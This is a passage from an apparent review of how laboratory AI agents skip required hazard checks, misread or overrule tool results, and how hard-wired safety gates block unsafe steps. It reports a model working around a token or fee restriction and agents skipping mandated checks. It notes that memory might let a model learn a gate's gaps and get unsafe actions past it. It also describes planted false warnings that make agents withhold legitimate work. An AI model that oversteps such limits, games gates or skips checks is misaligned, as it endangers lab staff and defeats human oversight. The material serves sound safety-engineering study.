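Researchers have suggested several causes but tested few of them. Elkoussy and Perez favour confidence in recall as the explanation, arguing that models fall back on memory when following the procedure takes a lot of effort. As evidence, they cite a link between accuracy and repository popularity, since models have presumably seen popular code more often in training and should answer questions about it better from memory. The main text reports that accuracy fell as popularity fell, but the detailed results in the appendix show the reverse, with 52% correct on the least popular repositories and 24% on the most popular. The popular repositories also tend to be larger and harder to search, so the comparison neither supports the recall explanation nor rules it out.

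Their other experiment used synthetic tasks in which tools with names like "tool_a" perform arithmetic, so the models had nothing useful to remember. Without any enforcement, seven models followed between 86% and 98% of the rules about how often to call each tool. Models may skip fewer tool calls when they can't guess the answer, but these tasks differ from the repository questions in too many other ways to be sure.

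Sun and colleagues' classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a task needed a tool. If the activations contain this information but the model's tool calls don't follow it, then a deliberate decision to rely on memory doesn't explain every skipped call.

Long traces don't seem to be the main reason models skip checks. The synthetic tasks needed between 2 and 50 calls, and compliance with the procedure typically varied by less than five percentage points between the easiest and hardest of the five difficulty levels. A laboratory campaign can run far beyond 50 calls, however. Long manuals don't seem to be the main reason either. Anand and colleagues found the customer-service tasks harder for every model than the cabin-safety tasks, although the cabin-safety manual has more than 16,000 words and the longest customer-service manual has fewer than 4,000. In 21% of its cabin-safety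 failures, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an answer without calling any tool. The researchers suspect the long manual contributed to this, but they didn't test it.

Sah and colleagues varied GPT-OSS-20B's turn limit in the retail tasks from 10 to 80. The share of tasks it completed without a violation stayed near zero, so a shortage of turns probably didn't cause the violations. This is a weak test of pressure to finish, since the model may not have been told its limit. In the John Doe case, the obstacle was a reluctant customer rather than a shortage of turns.

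The last suggestion is that training teaches models to skip checks. If training rewards only the final answer, it gives no reward for a check that leaves the answer unchanged. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that gave half its weight to following the procedure and a quarter to the correct answer. On the full set of synthetic tasks, its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Rewards can evidently teach a model to follow procedures. But they didn't train a comparison model on answers alone, so the experiment doesn't show that answer-based rewards caused the skipping.

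### When memory is right and the tool is wrong

Skipping a lookup is sometimes the better choice. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a web search tool and a code tool for 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. With the tools, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 39.9% for the 8B model and from 53.5% to 47.0% for the 32B model. In some cases the search returned a wrong identifier, and the model used it instead of the correct one it had given without tools. In others the search found nothing, and the model gave up on a question it could have answered from memory.

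In a version of the system where one model plans and hands the tool work to helpers, tool calls on the science questions fell from 72 to 5 when the planner used explicit reasoning, while accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.6%. On questions that require several linked facts from the web, the system searched heavily with or without reasoning, so the planner seems to have dropped mostly the calls it didn't need. But it sometimes made mistakes, such as deciding that a source was inaccessible without trying to open it.

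That argument works well against forcing lookups whose only purpose is to get the answer right, but it is much weaker for hazard checks. A required check also leaves evidence for a human reviewer and is meant to catch the rare case in which the model is confident and wrong. If a model's memory of hazards were right for 99% of substances, an agent that never checks would make no errors in most small tests, but would still handle about one substance in a hundred based on a false belief. Explicit reasoning might even lead models to skip more safety checks if it makes them better at judging when a task doesn't need a tool call, though none of these studies tested this.

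The cases where a bad search result replaced a correct answer from memory matter for safety. A model may correctly flag a substance as potentially dangerous, then withdraw the flag because a hazard list omits it. A hard-wired gate that uses the same list would also miss the substance. A safer design stops the step if either the model or the checker flags a hazard, though this causes more false alarms.

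### How far the figures carry over to laboratories

Laboratory agents very probably skip required checks too, but the rates measured by Anand and colleagues may not apply to them. Missing tool calls were the most common failure in every domain and for every model in that study, and the ChemCrow logs contain syntheses with no hazard check.

A lab agent could be more reliable than these figures suggest. Most of the models studied are small, and much stronger ones are now available. A single rule such as "screen every substance before use" is also easier to follow than a manual with dozens of conditional steps. A model may also take more care with a chemical hazard than with an order for a monitor, although that is a guess.

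A ChemCost agent, however, can't produce a good price without a quote, so it has a reason to do the lookup. A hazard check usually adds nothing to a synthesis plan, and an agent that skips it can still hand in a complete and correct-looking answer. In this respect, the mandatory lookups in Anand and colleagues' manuals are closer to hazard checks than the price quotes are.

The quote rates, 0.54 to 0.79, can still serve as hypothetical values of q in the earlier example, which had 20 hazardous steps and set r and o both to 0.9. The model-chosen check would then stop about 9 to 13 of the hazardous steps, while a full gate with the same checker would stop 18. A gate would need to cover only about 71% of the hazardous steps to match the top of that range.

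Measuring q directly would not be difficult. A researcher could give a lab agent simulated instruments and a set of tasks that each contain one hazardous step, order it to check every substance, and count the traces in which it called the checker with the right input before acting. If q is near 0.8, about 250 separate tasks would be enough to estimate q to within five percentage points. Repeating a few tasks many times would be less informative, because a model may handle the same task similarly each time. The hazards should also include obscure ones, which a model is less likely to suspect and check.

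## What models do with a warning once they have it

Even a correct warning prevents nothing if the model goes ahead anyway. In the earlier formula, o is the chance that a returned warning changes what the agent does. It is harder to measure than q because the trace shows whether the agent made a call, but an agent can react to a warning in several ways.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use risky third-party add-ons, distinguishes five reactions. An agent may run the risky step without noticing the risk, or notice it and run the step anyway. It may stop and abandon the whole task, or stop and finish the task by a safer route. Or it may take the safer route without telling the user about the risk. An agent that notices the risk and proceeds is easy to miscount as obedient, because its final answer can include a warning about the step it has already run. An agent that takes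 the safer route silently avoids the hazard, but the next person to handle the same material won't know about it.

Whether a model obeyed also depends on what the rule required. ChemCrow's prompt told the model to stop for a controlled chemical, but required only a warning in the answer for an explosive in a written plan. A fair count of o requires scoring the model's response to each warning against the rule that applied.

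### Five forms of result

A checker can return advisory text, a structured verdict, an error or an empty result, and a hard-wired check can also refuse to execute the step. If each well in the dye task holds 300 microlitres and the agent tries to add 400 microlitres of blue dye to one of them, the dye will at worst spill.

| Form | What comes back | How a model could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory text | A paragraph that describes the dye as low in toxicity and mentions the overflow near the end | It takes the reassuring opening as the verdict |
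| Structured verdict | Two fields, "hazardous: no" and "volume allowed: no" | It acts on the first field and misses the second |
| Error | A message that the lookup timed out | It counts the check as done because it made the call |
| Empty result | "No data found" for "blue dye" | It concludes that the step is safe |
| Refusal to execute | A message that the robot did not run the step | It assumes a formatting fault and sends two additions of 200 microlitres |

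The first four forms leave the decision to the model. A refusal prevents the spill however the model interprets the message, but the model's next call still matters. Two additions of 200 microlitres could cause a spill together, yet each would pass a check that looks at one call at a time. Elkoussy and Perez found that models rarely repeat a blocked call, but this doesn't show how often they reword one.

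A model can also read a clear verdict too broadly. In the nitroglycerin log from ur-whitelab, the model's written answer describes ExplosiveCheck as a check for whether the compound is "an explosive or a chemical weapon", but the tool tests only for explosives. The mistake did no harm in that run, because the result was positive and the model declined to give a plan. After a negative result, the model would have made the same mistake by clearing a compound that no tool had compared with the weapons lists.

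### "No data found" read as "safe"

The meaning of an empty result depends on the source. A list of controlled chemicals is complete, so if the lookup worked and the identifier was right, an empty result means that the substance isn't on the list. An empty result from a hazard database means only that the database has no record of the substance, which may still be hazardous. ChemCrow used both kinds of source, and a model could receive nearly the same words from each.

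Suppose 10% of the substances a laboratory handles are hazardous, and hazardous and harmless substances are equally likely to be missing from the database. Then 10% of the substances with no record are also hazardous, so finding no record doesn't change the risk. A model that interprets "no data found" as "safe" treats the risk as zero. The error is worst for newly designed molecules, since almost none of them will have a record.

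A record can also omit a hazard. *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), warns that a hazard missing from a data sheet may still be real. Its example is an explosion and fire at Optima Belle in West Virginia in December 2020, which killed one person and seriously injured two. The US Chemical Safety Board cited a data sheet that omitted known hazards as a contributing cause. AIChE also notes that many common laboratory solvents slowly form potentially explosive peroxides. That hazard depends on the bottle's age and storage, which a lookup by name can't reveal.

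Bad inputs also produce empty results. Huang and colleagues describe runs in which an invalid molecular structure, entered early, spoiled every later step. If a typing error reaches a hazard checker, the checker can return "no data found", which the model can then take as permission to proceed. Most of this misreading happens because the checker uses one phrase for an invalid identifier, a missing record, a record with no hazard classification and a record that positively states there is no hazard. A developer can make it less likely by giving each case its own message.

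### Whether models overrule their tools

A model may understand a warning and still disbelieve it. Huang and colleagues report that in some cases the model ignored a tool's result, especially when the result contradicted what it had learned in training. They don't say how often. Their human reviewers rated about 85% of a sample of 400 answers as factually correct, so ignored results that led to a wrong answer must have made up less than the remaining 15% or so, which includes factual errors of every kind. Huang and colleagues suggest explicitly ranking tool outputs above the model's own knowledge, but did not test this. Such a rule would help when a warning is correct, but it would also make the model defer to a checker that is wrong.

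An older error analysis suggests that models seldom overrule a tool that answers the question directly. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built a chemistry agent with 29 tools. A chemistry expert and two doctoral students sorted the failures of the GPT-4o version into three types. A reasoning error is a misjudgement by the model, such as misinterpreting a tool's output or overlooking information from an earlier step. A grounding error is a call to the wrong tool or with the wrong input. A tool error occurs when a tool fails, returns something false or contradicts another tool.

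| | Specialised tasks, such as predicting a reaction's product | High-school and college chemistry questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors analysed | 102 | 64 |
| Main type | Tool errors, over 99% | Reasoning errors, over 90% |

At most one of the agent's 102 failures on specialised tasks can have come from discarding a correct tool result, which the reviewers would have classed as a reasoning error. The agent picked the right tool and passed on its output, including the mistakes. On the exam questions, the agent did worse with tools (71.0%) than GPT-4o did without them (80.5%), mostly because it made small errors partway through an otherwise sound method. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their outputs distracts the model from the main problem, and that outputs that conflict with its own knowledge confuse it.

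A hazard warning in a long synthesis partly resembles both groups. The checker answers a narrow question directly, as the specialised tools did, but the model may have to apply the answer many steps later, while working on something else, which is where the exam errors arose. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the counts are more useful for classifying failures than for estimating their rates.

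The most extensive recent evidence comes from Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They let 14 models call a tool, secretly replaced the relevant part of the result with something false, and counted how often the falsehood reached the final answer. A plausible wrong answer planted in web search results reached the final answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after a doctored search. When a code executor returned wrong numbers, models gave up correct answers 33.5% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up a correct answer in 33% to 40% of the search cases.

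These results are mostly encouraging for o, since a model that believes a false search result will probably believe a true warning. But it could also believe a false all-clear and dismiss a hazard it had already recognised.

The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. Models adopted false results less often for facts that never change, which they are more likely to have learned. So models are probably most likely to ignore warnings about familiar substances in an unfamiliar condition, such as an ordinary solvent that has formed peroxides in an old bottle. A model will have learned little about an obscure intermediate, so it will tend to accept whatever the checker returns.

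A model that expresses doubt in its written reasoning may not act on it. Yang and colleagues found traces in which the model questioned the tool's result, and even stated the right value, then gave the user the wrong one without mentioning the conflict. Telling the models to verify results made them adopt fewer false ones from all three tools tested, and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct. Labelling a search result as low in reliability also helped somewhat. A hazard checker could attach a similar label to an all-clear based on an incomplete record.

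### From recognising a hazard to changing the plan

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that recognise a hazard also judge the risk correctly and plan around it. The researchers photographed 164 robot tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and asked 33 models to name the unsafe factors, judge the level of risk and write a plan. The right response was to stop and alert someone in moderate-risk scenes, and to refuse in high-risk ones. The plan score is another model's rating of whether the plan would work within the safety rules, and the pass rate is the share of plans that matched an expert's.

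| | Unsafe factors found | Risk judged correctly, moderate- and high-risk scenes | Plan score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained humans | 84.8% | 94.5% | 88.4 | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.4% | 67.1% | 86.6 | 50.0% |
| GPT-o3 | 69.0% | 54.3% | 79.3 | 40.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67.5% | 77.1% | 73.7 | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 70.0% | 78.4 | 32.9% |

Across all the models, those that identified hazards more accurately also judged dangerous scenes better, a relationship Sun, Chi and colleagues describe as linear. But a generally stronger model should do better at both, so this comparison between models doesn't show that noticing a particular hazard changes what a model does next. GPT-o3 found about twice as many of the unsafe factors as GPT-4o but underestimated the risk more often, in 45.7% of the dangerous scenes compared with 28.6% for GPT-4o.

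The more important gap is between the last two columns, where the judging model rated GPT-4o's plans highly but they matched the expert's plan only a third of the time. Some mismatches may be acceptable, since a task can have several safe plans, but that can't explain most of the gap, because the human participants' plans matched 85.4% of the time. A fluent plan that mentions safety is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped where it should.

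No tool gave these models a warning, so they had to find the hazards in camera images. Many failures were visual errors, particularly with transparent glassware. A written warning would remove that difficulty. In a separate test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, removing the explicit safety rules from the prompt substantially lowered safety performance, so written safety information does affect what models do.

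### When the checker times out

When a checker fails, it returns no warning, and the agent has to decide what the lack of a warning means. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with tools that malfunction in ways an agent can recover from. Some tools time out or crash, others change their output format, and some contradict each other. The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of the tasks. The models averaged about 33% on the tasks with timeouts and other execution failures.

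After the first failed call, the models most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of runs depending on the model. Fewer than 12% of runs ended at that first failure. Of the runs that eventually failed, 48.6% were "ineffective continuation", in which the agent kept calling tools without making progress, and 26.7% were "early abandonment", in which it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. The cut-offs between the categories are medians for the number of calls, so the exact shares partly reflect the researchers' choice of cut-offs.

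A retry is a sensible response to a brief timeout. If each call had an independent 10% chance of timing out, three attempts would leave only one check in a thousand without a result. During an outage, all three attempts fail, and the result depends on what the agent does next. In the earlier example, with 20 hazardous steps and q at 0.8, the agent would call the unavailable checker for 16 of them. Proceeding without a verdict would let all 20 go ahead, while always halting would block those 16 and every safe step the agent tried to check.

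The benchmark can't show which of these a lab agent would choose. Its tasks need the tool's output, so an agent that continues without it usually gets the answer wrong. A synthesis can succeed without the hazard check's output, so continuing is more dangerous in a laboratory than the word "ineffective" suggests. The ChemCrow run that proceeded "with caution" after an error in its explosives check is a single example of continuing. Early abandonment counts as a failure in the benchmark. It would be the safer outcome in a laboratory if the agent really stopped, but the category also includes agents that submit an unsupported answer.

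Tian and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on 200 of the tasks. They told five models what was wrong with the tools after a failed attempt, and accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, which made up most of the loss caused by the faulty tools. Ten extra rounds without the explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Since the models could often recover once they were told what had happened, the wording of a checker's error message probably matters a lot. A message that reads only "Timeout" leaves the model to work out the problem. A checker could instead return "The hazard service did not respond and no check took place; retry once, then stop", which includes both the diagnosis and the rule to follow. The model can still disregard the rule, which is the argument for having code fail closed.

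Errors caused by bad input are easier to repair. In Huang and colleagues' system, a program caught each failed script and returned the error to the model for another try. Tool executions failed 18% of the time with this loop and 47% without it.

### Working around a restriction, and stopping too readily

Capable models sometimes treat an obstacle as a problem to solve. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

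There is also good evidence of the opposite tendency. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports experiments in which false warnings could make agents from three model families withhold legitimate actions. The warnings were planted in content that outsiders could write to, such as a note an agent might read during its work. Prompting the agents to put caution first could make this worse. The effect varied considerably with the model, the environment and the wording of the risk, so a single value of o for "language models" would mean little. An agent might obey one checker more often than another that detects the same hazard, because the first describes it more vividly.

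These experiments come closest to measuring o directly, but the stops they counted were responses to false warnings about legitimate actions. None of the studies planted a true hazard warning in a lab agent's tool results and counted how often the agent went ahead. The ChemCrow logs contain two refusals after a positive result, but GPT-4 refused one of those requests even without tools.

It seems likely that o is well above 0.5 when the warning is clear and specific and the model has no strong opinion on the substance. The uncertainty still matters because, with q at 0.8 and r at 0.9, the model-chosen check stops about 7 of the 20 hazardous steps if o is 0.5, and about 14 if the model always obeys.

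Raising o by prompting also makes an agent more likely to stop for false warnings, including any that an outsider has planted. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* reports that agents completed more of their legitimate work when they verified where a warning came from, although this defence had limits against forged warnings. If a laboratory's hazard checker is a known tool with its own channel, the agent can give its result more weight than a sentence about danger in a downloaded protocol, provided the developer has kept the two apart.

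## Checks that run before every laboratory step

Hard-wired checks that can block a step don't depend on the model to run them or act on their results. The simplest are a few lines of code inside the tools that move the instruments.

### Limits inside the instrument tools

The agent in *EAA* uses GPT-5 to operate an X-ray microscope at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source. If the model requests a motor position outside EAA's range limits, the instrument function raises an exception, an error that stops the function before the motor moves. The mistake only adds one turn to the loop, in which the model can correct its call.

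Range limits can't cover code that the model writes. EAA has two tools that run such code, one for Python and one for Bash, a language for operating a computer. By default, a person must approve every call to either tool, and users can require the same approval for any other tool. EAA can also run these tools in a container, an isolated environment that limits the files and network connections the code can reach. The container can also stop the code from bypassing the range limits if the developer uses it to block access to the motor controller.

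EAA uses a warning where a block would be too strict. To focus the microscope, the agent should scan across a thin line, move the lens and then take a new image. Code always compares the agent's calls with this order and warns the model when they differ, but the model decides whether to carry on. In a demonstration, the first line scan showed no clear peak, so the agent repeated it and triggered the warning. Repeating the scan was the right decision, and a hard block would have prevented it.

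The demonstrations covered focusing, searching for a feature and scanning on request. None included an attempt to provoke a forbidden motor command, so they don't show how often the agent would hit the limits or whether the limits are complete.

Tripathi and colleagues put a fuller set of limits in their motor server. Before each command, the server checks whether the target is in range, whether a limit switch has tripped, whether the move covers more than half of the motor's travel, whether the speed is allowed and whether a continuous movement would last too long. The check on large moves catches distant targets that a range check alone would pass.

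### From proposed action to dispatch

A check inside one tool usually has access only to that tool's inputs. The gate in *LabEvolver* compares every robot action, before it runs, with a record of the whole bench. The robot is a single arm with a gripper, a depth camera, a balance and a water-quality meter. In one task, it pours in reagents to bring a solution to about pH 5. A step in that task goes as follows.

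1. A perception module uses camera images and instrument readings to record where the arm is, what is on the bench and what each vessel holds. For the mixing beaker, the record includes the mass of the solution and its latest pH.
2. The model reads the goal and the record, then chooses one of 11 types of action and fills in the details. If the pH is too high, it might propose pouring a certain amount of acid into the beaker.
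3. The interface layer of the gate checks that the call is well formed. A pour with no target vessel, for example, should fail here.
4. The procedure layer checks that the action fits the progress of the experiment. The rule against taking the pH meter while the arm holds a test tube belongs to this layer.
5. The physical layer checks that the action, or the measurement it requests, is feasible in the recorded state.
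6. If all three layers pass the action, the program sends it to the robot and updates the record with the result. If any layer fails it, the robot doesn't move. The gate writes a log entry that identifies the violation, and the model uses the entry to plan again.

An action needs approval from every layer, so adding a layer cannot reduce the number of blocked actions. The extra layer may catch more hazards, but it may also stop more harmless steps.

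None of the three layers screens for chemical hazards. No check in the published description would stop the arm from pouring acid into bleach if the call was well formed and the pour was feasible. A developer would have to add rules on incompatible substances, such as those *LabGuard* derives from written laboratory rules. People write LabEvolver's safety rules by hand, and its developers acknowledge that the rules may not suit new operations or new kinds of failure.

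### What a fall in intercepts can show

After each trial, LabEvolver stores lessons for later ones, including which actions the gate blocked and how to avoid such failures. Its developers report that in the pH 5 task, the full system reduced gate intercepts by 60.0% and completion time by 48.2% compared with ReAct, a standard agent loop in which the model reasons before each action but carries nothing over from earlier trials. Both figures are based on results summed across DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

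| Method | Reagent additions | Gate intercepts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 17 | 5 | 4,649 s |
| LabEvolver without memory | 14 | 18 | 4,500 s |
| LabEvolver with memory | 7 | 2 | 2,406 s |

The 60.0% reduction is a fall from five intercepts to two, apparently with one run per model. A third intercept would have made it 40%. The time saving is slightly better supported because all three models became faster, though by amounts ranging from 14% for Qwen to 65% for DeepSeek.

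Even a large, well-measured fall in intercepts wouldn't show that the gate made the laboratory safer, because the gate was active in every run and there is no comparison without it. Intercepts can fall because the model proposes fewer bad actions, fewer actions of any kind, or bad actions that the gate doesn't recognise. Here, fewer actions could explain most of the change, since there were 0.29 intercepts per reagent addition both with ReAct and with LabEvolver's memory. This is a rough measure because additions are only part of what the arm does. The rate did fall from 1.29 in LabEvolver's loop without memory to 0.29 with memory, but 15 of the 18 intercepts without memory came from Qwen.

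An agent with few intercepts can also fail. One that chose actions without reasoning first had only two intercepts across the three models and never reached the target pH.

Memory might help a model get unsafe actions past the gate, a possibility worth testing. The stored safety lessons come from what the gate blocked, so the model can learn the gate's rules from them. If those rules have gaps, the model could learn to satisfy them and still do something unsafe. An expert could check by reviewing the actions that the gate approved, with and without the memory.

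### Safe operation as a set of constraints

LabEvolver's gate is a set of rules for one robot. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a general framework for self-driving laboratories, in which AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. It represents the laboratory as a state x, a list of numbers such as temperatures, pressures, arm positions and the amount in each container. Each safety rule is a function of that state, and operation is safe when

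c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every rule i

For a well that holds 300 microlitres, the rule is c(x) = v − 300, where v is the volume in the well. At 200 microlitres, c is −100, which satisfies the rule. Adding another 200 microlitres would raise c to +100 and break the rule. A rule about incompatible chemicals can take the same form if code assigns it a number, such as 1 when acid and bleach are in the same vessel and −1 otherwise.

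For an unsafe command, *Safe-SDL* proposes the smallest change that makes it safe. If the AI requests u_AI, the controller instead sends

u* = the safe command u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖²

A safe request passes unchanged. In the dye task, a request to add 200 microlitres to a well that already holds 200 would become a request for 100.

Heating needs more care, because a reactor at 79 °C satisfies a limit of 80 °C even if its temperature is rising fast. *Safe-SDL* therefore limits how quickly the safety margin may shrink. Suppose the margin is h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature, and the heater raises T by u degrees a minute. With the simplest version of the limit,

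u ≤ γ(80 − T)

If γ is 0.1 per minute, the heater may raise the temperature by at most 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, but by only 0.2 °C a minute at 78 °C. At 60 °C, the check reduces a request for 5 °C a minute to 2 °C a minute and leaves a request for 1 °C a minute unchanged. The temperature can approach 80 °C but never exceed it. Control engineers call h a control barrier function.

This guarantee fails if the equipment is too weak to make the correction. Suppose the reactor is at 79 °C and the reaction adds 3 °C a minute. The rule then requires cooling of at least 2.9 °C a minute. If the cooler can lower the temperature by only 2 °C a minute, no command satisfies the rule. The gate would have had to act before the agent added the reagent that started the reaction.

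Small corrections are better suited to speeds and heating rates than to recipes. Adding 100 microlitres of dye instead of 200 prevents a spill but produces the wrong colour, and an agent that doesn't know about the change will misinterpret the result. If the hazard is the choice of substance, a small correction usually can't fix it. In both cases, blocking the step and stating the reason is better.

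### Simulating a step before doing it

*Safe-SDL* handles separate commands with a sequence modelled on database transactions, which either finish completely or don't take effect.

| Stage | What would happen in the dye task |
|---|---|
| Create | The agent requests 200 microlitres in a well, and the system logs the request |
| Read | The system reserves the robot and the plate, and records their current state |
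| Simulate | A digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory, plays through the whole step |
| Test | Code compares the simulated states with every rule |
| Do | The robot dispenses the dye, and the system aborts if sensor readings depart too far from the simulation |
| Confirm | The system checks that the well holds the expected volume, then releases the equipment |

If the test or the execution fails, the system aborts the step, logs the failure and tries to restore the earlier state. Unlike an unfinished database transaction, some laboratory steps can't be undone. A robot can't remove blue dye from a mixed solution, for example, so most of the protection for such steps has to come before the robot moves.

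The main example in *Safe-SDL* is a planner that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the gate rejects the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper describes this as a documented intervention but gives no data from the run, and it leaves deployment results to future versions. It also cites ChemCrow as a system that intercepts requests for prohibited compounds, although in ChemCrow's published logs the model itself had to call the check.

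### What researchers have tested

Two papers from October 2026 build on *Safe-SDL*. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system at Google in which commands must pass a simulation before they reach a real liquid-handling robot. The agent, running on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon, submits a block of commands. The controller copies its current record of the bench and runs the commands on the copy, checking for problems such as overflowing wells, closed lids, missing tips and collisions. It repeats the check when the agent dispatches the block, because the bench may have changed since.

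In one experiment, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent then mixed the liquid with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm. This is good evidence that a simulation gate can catch a physical mistake in a working laboratory, but it is only a case study, and Delley and colleagues don't estimate what share of such mistakes the gate would catch.

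*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Safe-SDL*, specifies a gate that checks each action before it starts and keeps monitoring while the laboratory waits for a reaction or for something to cool. The team has built the software that sends commands to devices and logs them, but the gate is still a proposal.

| Part of the framework | Status |
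|---|---|
| Limits on volumes and geometry | Delley and colleagues ran these on a real robot with food dyes and water |
| Simulation before each block of commands | Delley and colleagues ran this on the same robot |
| Rules on chemical compatibility | Part of the same gate, but dyes and water gave them nothing hazardous to catch |
| Smallest safe correction of a command | Proposal, untested in either October paper |
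| Continuous monitoring with a block on stale data | Proposal by Zhang and colleagues, who list safety statistics as pending |

The tested parts mostly protect the equipment and the experiment, and those that would matter most for a dangerous reaction remain untested. Delley and colleagues also leave biosecurity screening of DNA and RNA synthesis to future work. Zhang and colleagues say that chemical hazards outside their formal rules need separate controls and human approval.

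### Every route to the equipment

Full coverage (g = 1) for a laboratory gate corresponds to complete mediation, the computer-security principle that a system must check every access to every object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes control code for trapped-ion experiments and can reach the laboratory only through a safety gate. The gate scans each script for forbidden code, runs it in a simulator and checks every simulated hardware operation against the operator's limits. If the script passes, the gate issues a single-use token for that exact call. The agent can't change a number after approval, because the token would no longer match.

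The researchers then tested the gate with 1,932 scripts, 631 of which were legitimate calibration scripts, and also ran about 250 tests of its internal parts. The gate rejected every direct attempt to push a configured device past its limit and approved all the legitimate scripts. If those legitimate scripts were a fair sample of normal work, the gate would very likely reject fewer than 0.5% of legitimate scripts in use. A laboratory that often adds new devices would have more interruptions, because the gate blocks any device that has no configured limits.

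The tests also found gaps. The scan recognises known patterns, so it can miss forbidden code in an unfamiliar form, and the simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the hardware. The clearest breach of complete mediation is that a background process can run agent-written files the gate has not yet reviewed. Wang and colleagues left this route open to keep the agent efficient, but they plan to close it. A developer bypass also remained available during the initial deployment. Even a team that designed for full coverage accepted exceptions for convenience, so a laboratory should test g instead of inferring it from a diagram.

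The oven that supplies atoms to the trap is especially hazardous, so the team gave it a separate power supply and gave the agent no interface to it. This protection doesn't depend on a checker's judgement.

### A correct record of the laboratory

A gate that uses the state of the laboratory is reliable only if its record of that state is accurate. If the record lists a well as empty when it already holds 200 microlitres, the gate will approve an addition that makes the well overflow.

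Such an error arose in Delley and colleagues' experiment with the trough. After the gate prevented a collision, the agent worked around the problem by mixing with seven tips, which left a film of concentrated dye inside them. The film added about 4.9 microlitres to a later 12-microlitre transfer, an error of about 41%. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so at first it appeared to be the faulty one. The agent found the cause by leaving a different tip dry and observing that the apparent fault moved to that tip. The gate couldn't detect the error because the simulator didn't model the film.

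In another of their experiments, each step in a series of dilutions should have halved the dye concentration. Dye settled at the bottom of the wells, and for three of the four colours each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. After five such steps, a record based on perfect halving would list 1/32 of the original concentration, when the real figure would be about 1/6. This error ruins a measurement when the substance is food dye, but if the substance were toxic, a gate that enforced a concentration limit would be using a figure about five times too low.

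The record can also list the wrong substance. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an automated synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. Mass spectrometry couldn't distinguish the two, so the system treated the synthesis as successful and continued to the next reactions. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance as a second kind of measurement.

A lost message can cause an agent to repeat a step that has already been done. If a robot adds 200 microlitres of dye to a well but its reply never arrives, an agent that repeats the command would bring the total to 400 microlitres. Zhang and colleagues propose giving each command a fixed identifier so that the program can recognise a repeat. They also distinguish commands that a device has accepted from those it has completed.

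Approvals can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues' gate keeps a record of the scripts it has approved to avoid simulating them again. If an operator later tightens a limit, the old approval remains valid until the operator cancels it. *VERID*'s second check at dispatch is safer in this respect, though it takes more computing time.

The gate runs before a script's measurements have been made. The trapped-ion simulator's light detector always returns a count of zero, so when later steps depend on a measurement, the simulation follows only one path through the script. The gate rejects such scripts when it recognises them. This had little effect on the team's calibrations, which fixed every operation in advance, but it would rule out many experiments that must react to a measurement within a single script.

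### When the gate has no answer

Sometimes a check can't return a result because a database is offline, a sensor has stopped responding or nobody has entered a limit for the device. The gate must then either block the step (fail closed) or let it run (fail open).

All the systems in the table fail closed, though one is only a proposal. A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a device is still connected.

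| What is missing | System | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for a device | Wang and colleagues | The gate blocks the step and refers it to the operator |
| Connection to the simulator | Wang and colleagues | The gate blocks the step and refers it to the operator |
| A file that an analysis needs | Tripathi and colleagues | The system reports the missing file and doesn't run the analysis |
| A valid sensor reading or a heartbeat | Zhang and colleagues, proposal | The gate blocks pending actions and starts a preset safe response |

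The argument for failing open is that most of the steps a gate blocks during an outage are harmless. Let p be the chance that an unchecked step is hazardous, H the cost of letting a hazardous step through, and B the cost of blocking a safe one. On average, failing closed costs less when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 steps were hazardous, so p is 0.02 and failing closed is better if H is more than 49 times B. If the worst outcome is a spilled well of dye, failing open may be reasonable. A fire or toxic release would be far worse than 49 delayed steps.

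This calculation assumes that missing results are no more common for hazardous steps than for safe ones. They may well be more common for hazardous steps if new or unusual substances are both riskier and less likely to have a record. That would raise p and strengthen the case for failing closed. Failing open also lets a step bypass the gate whenever the checker crashes, even if the cause is only a badly formed query.

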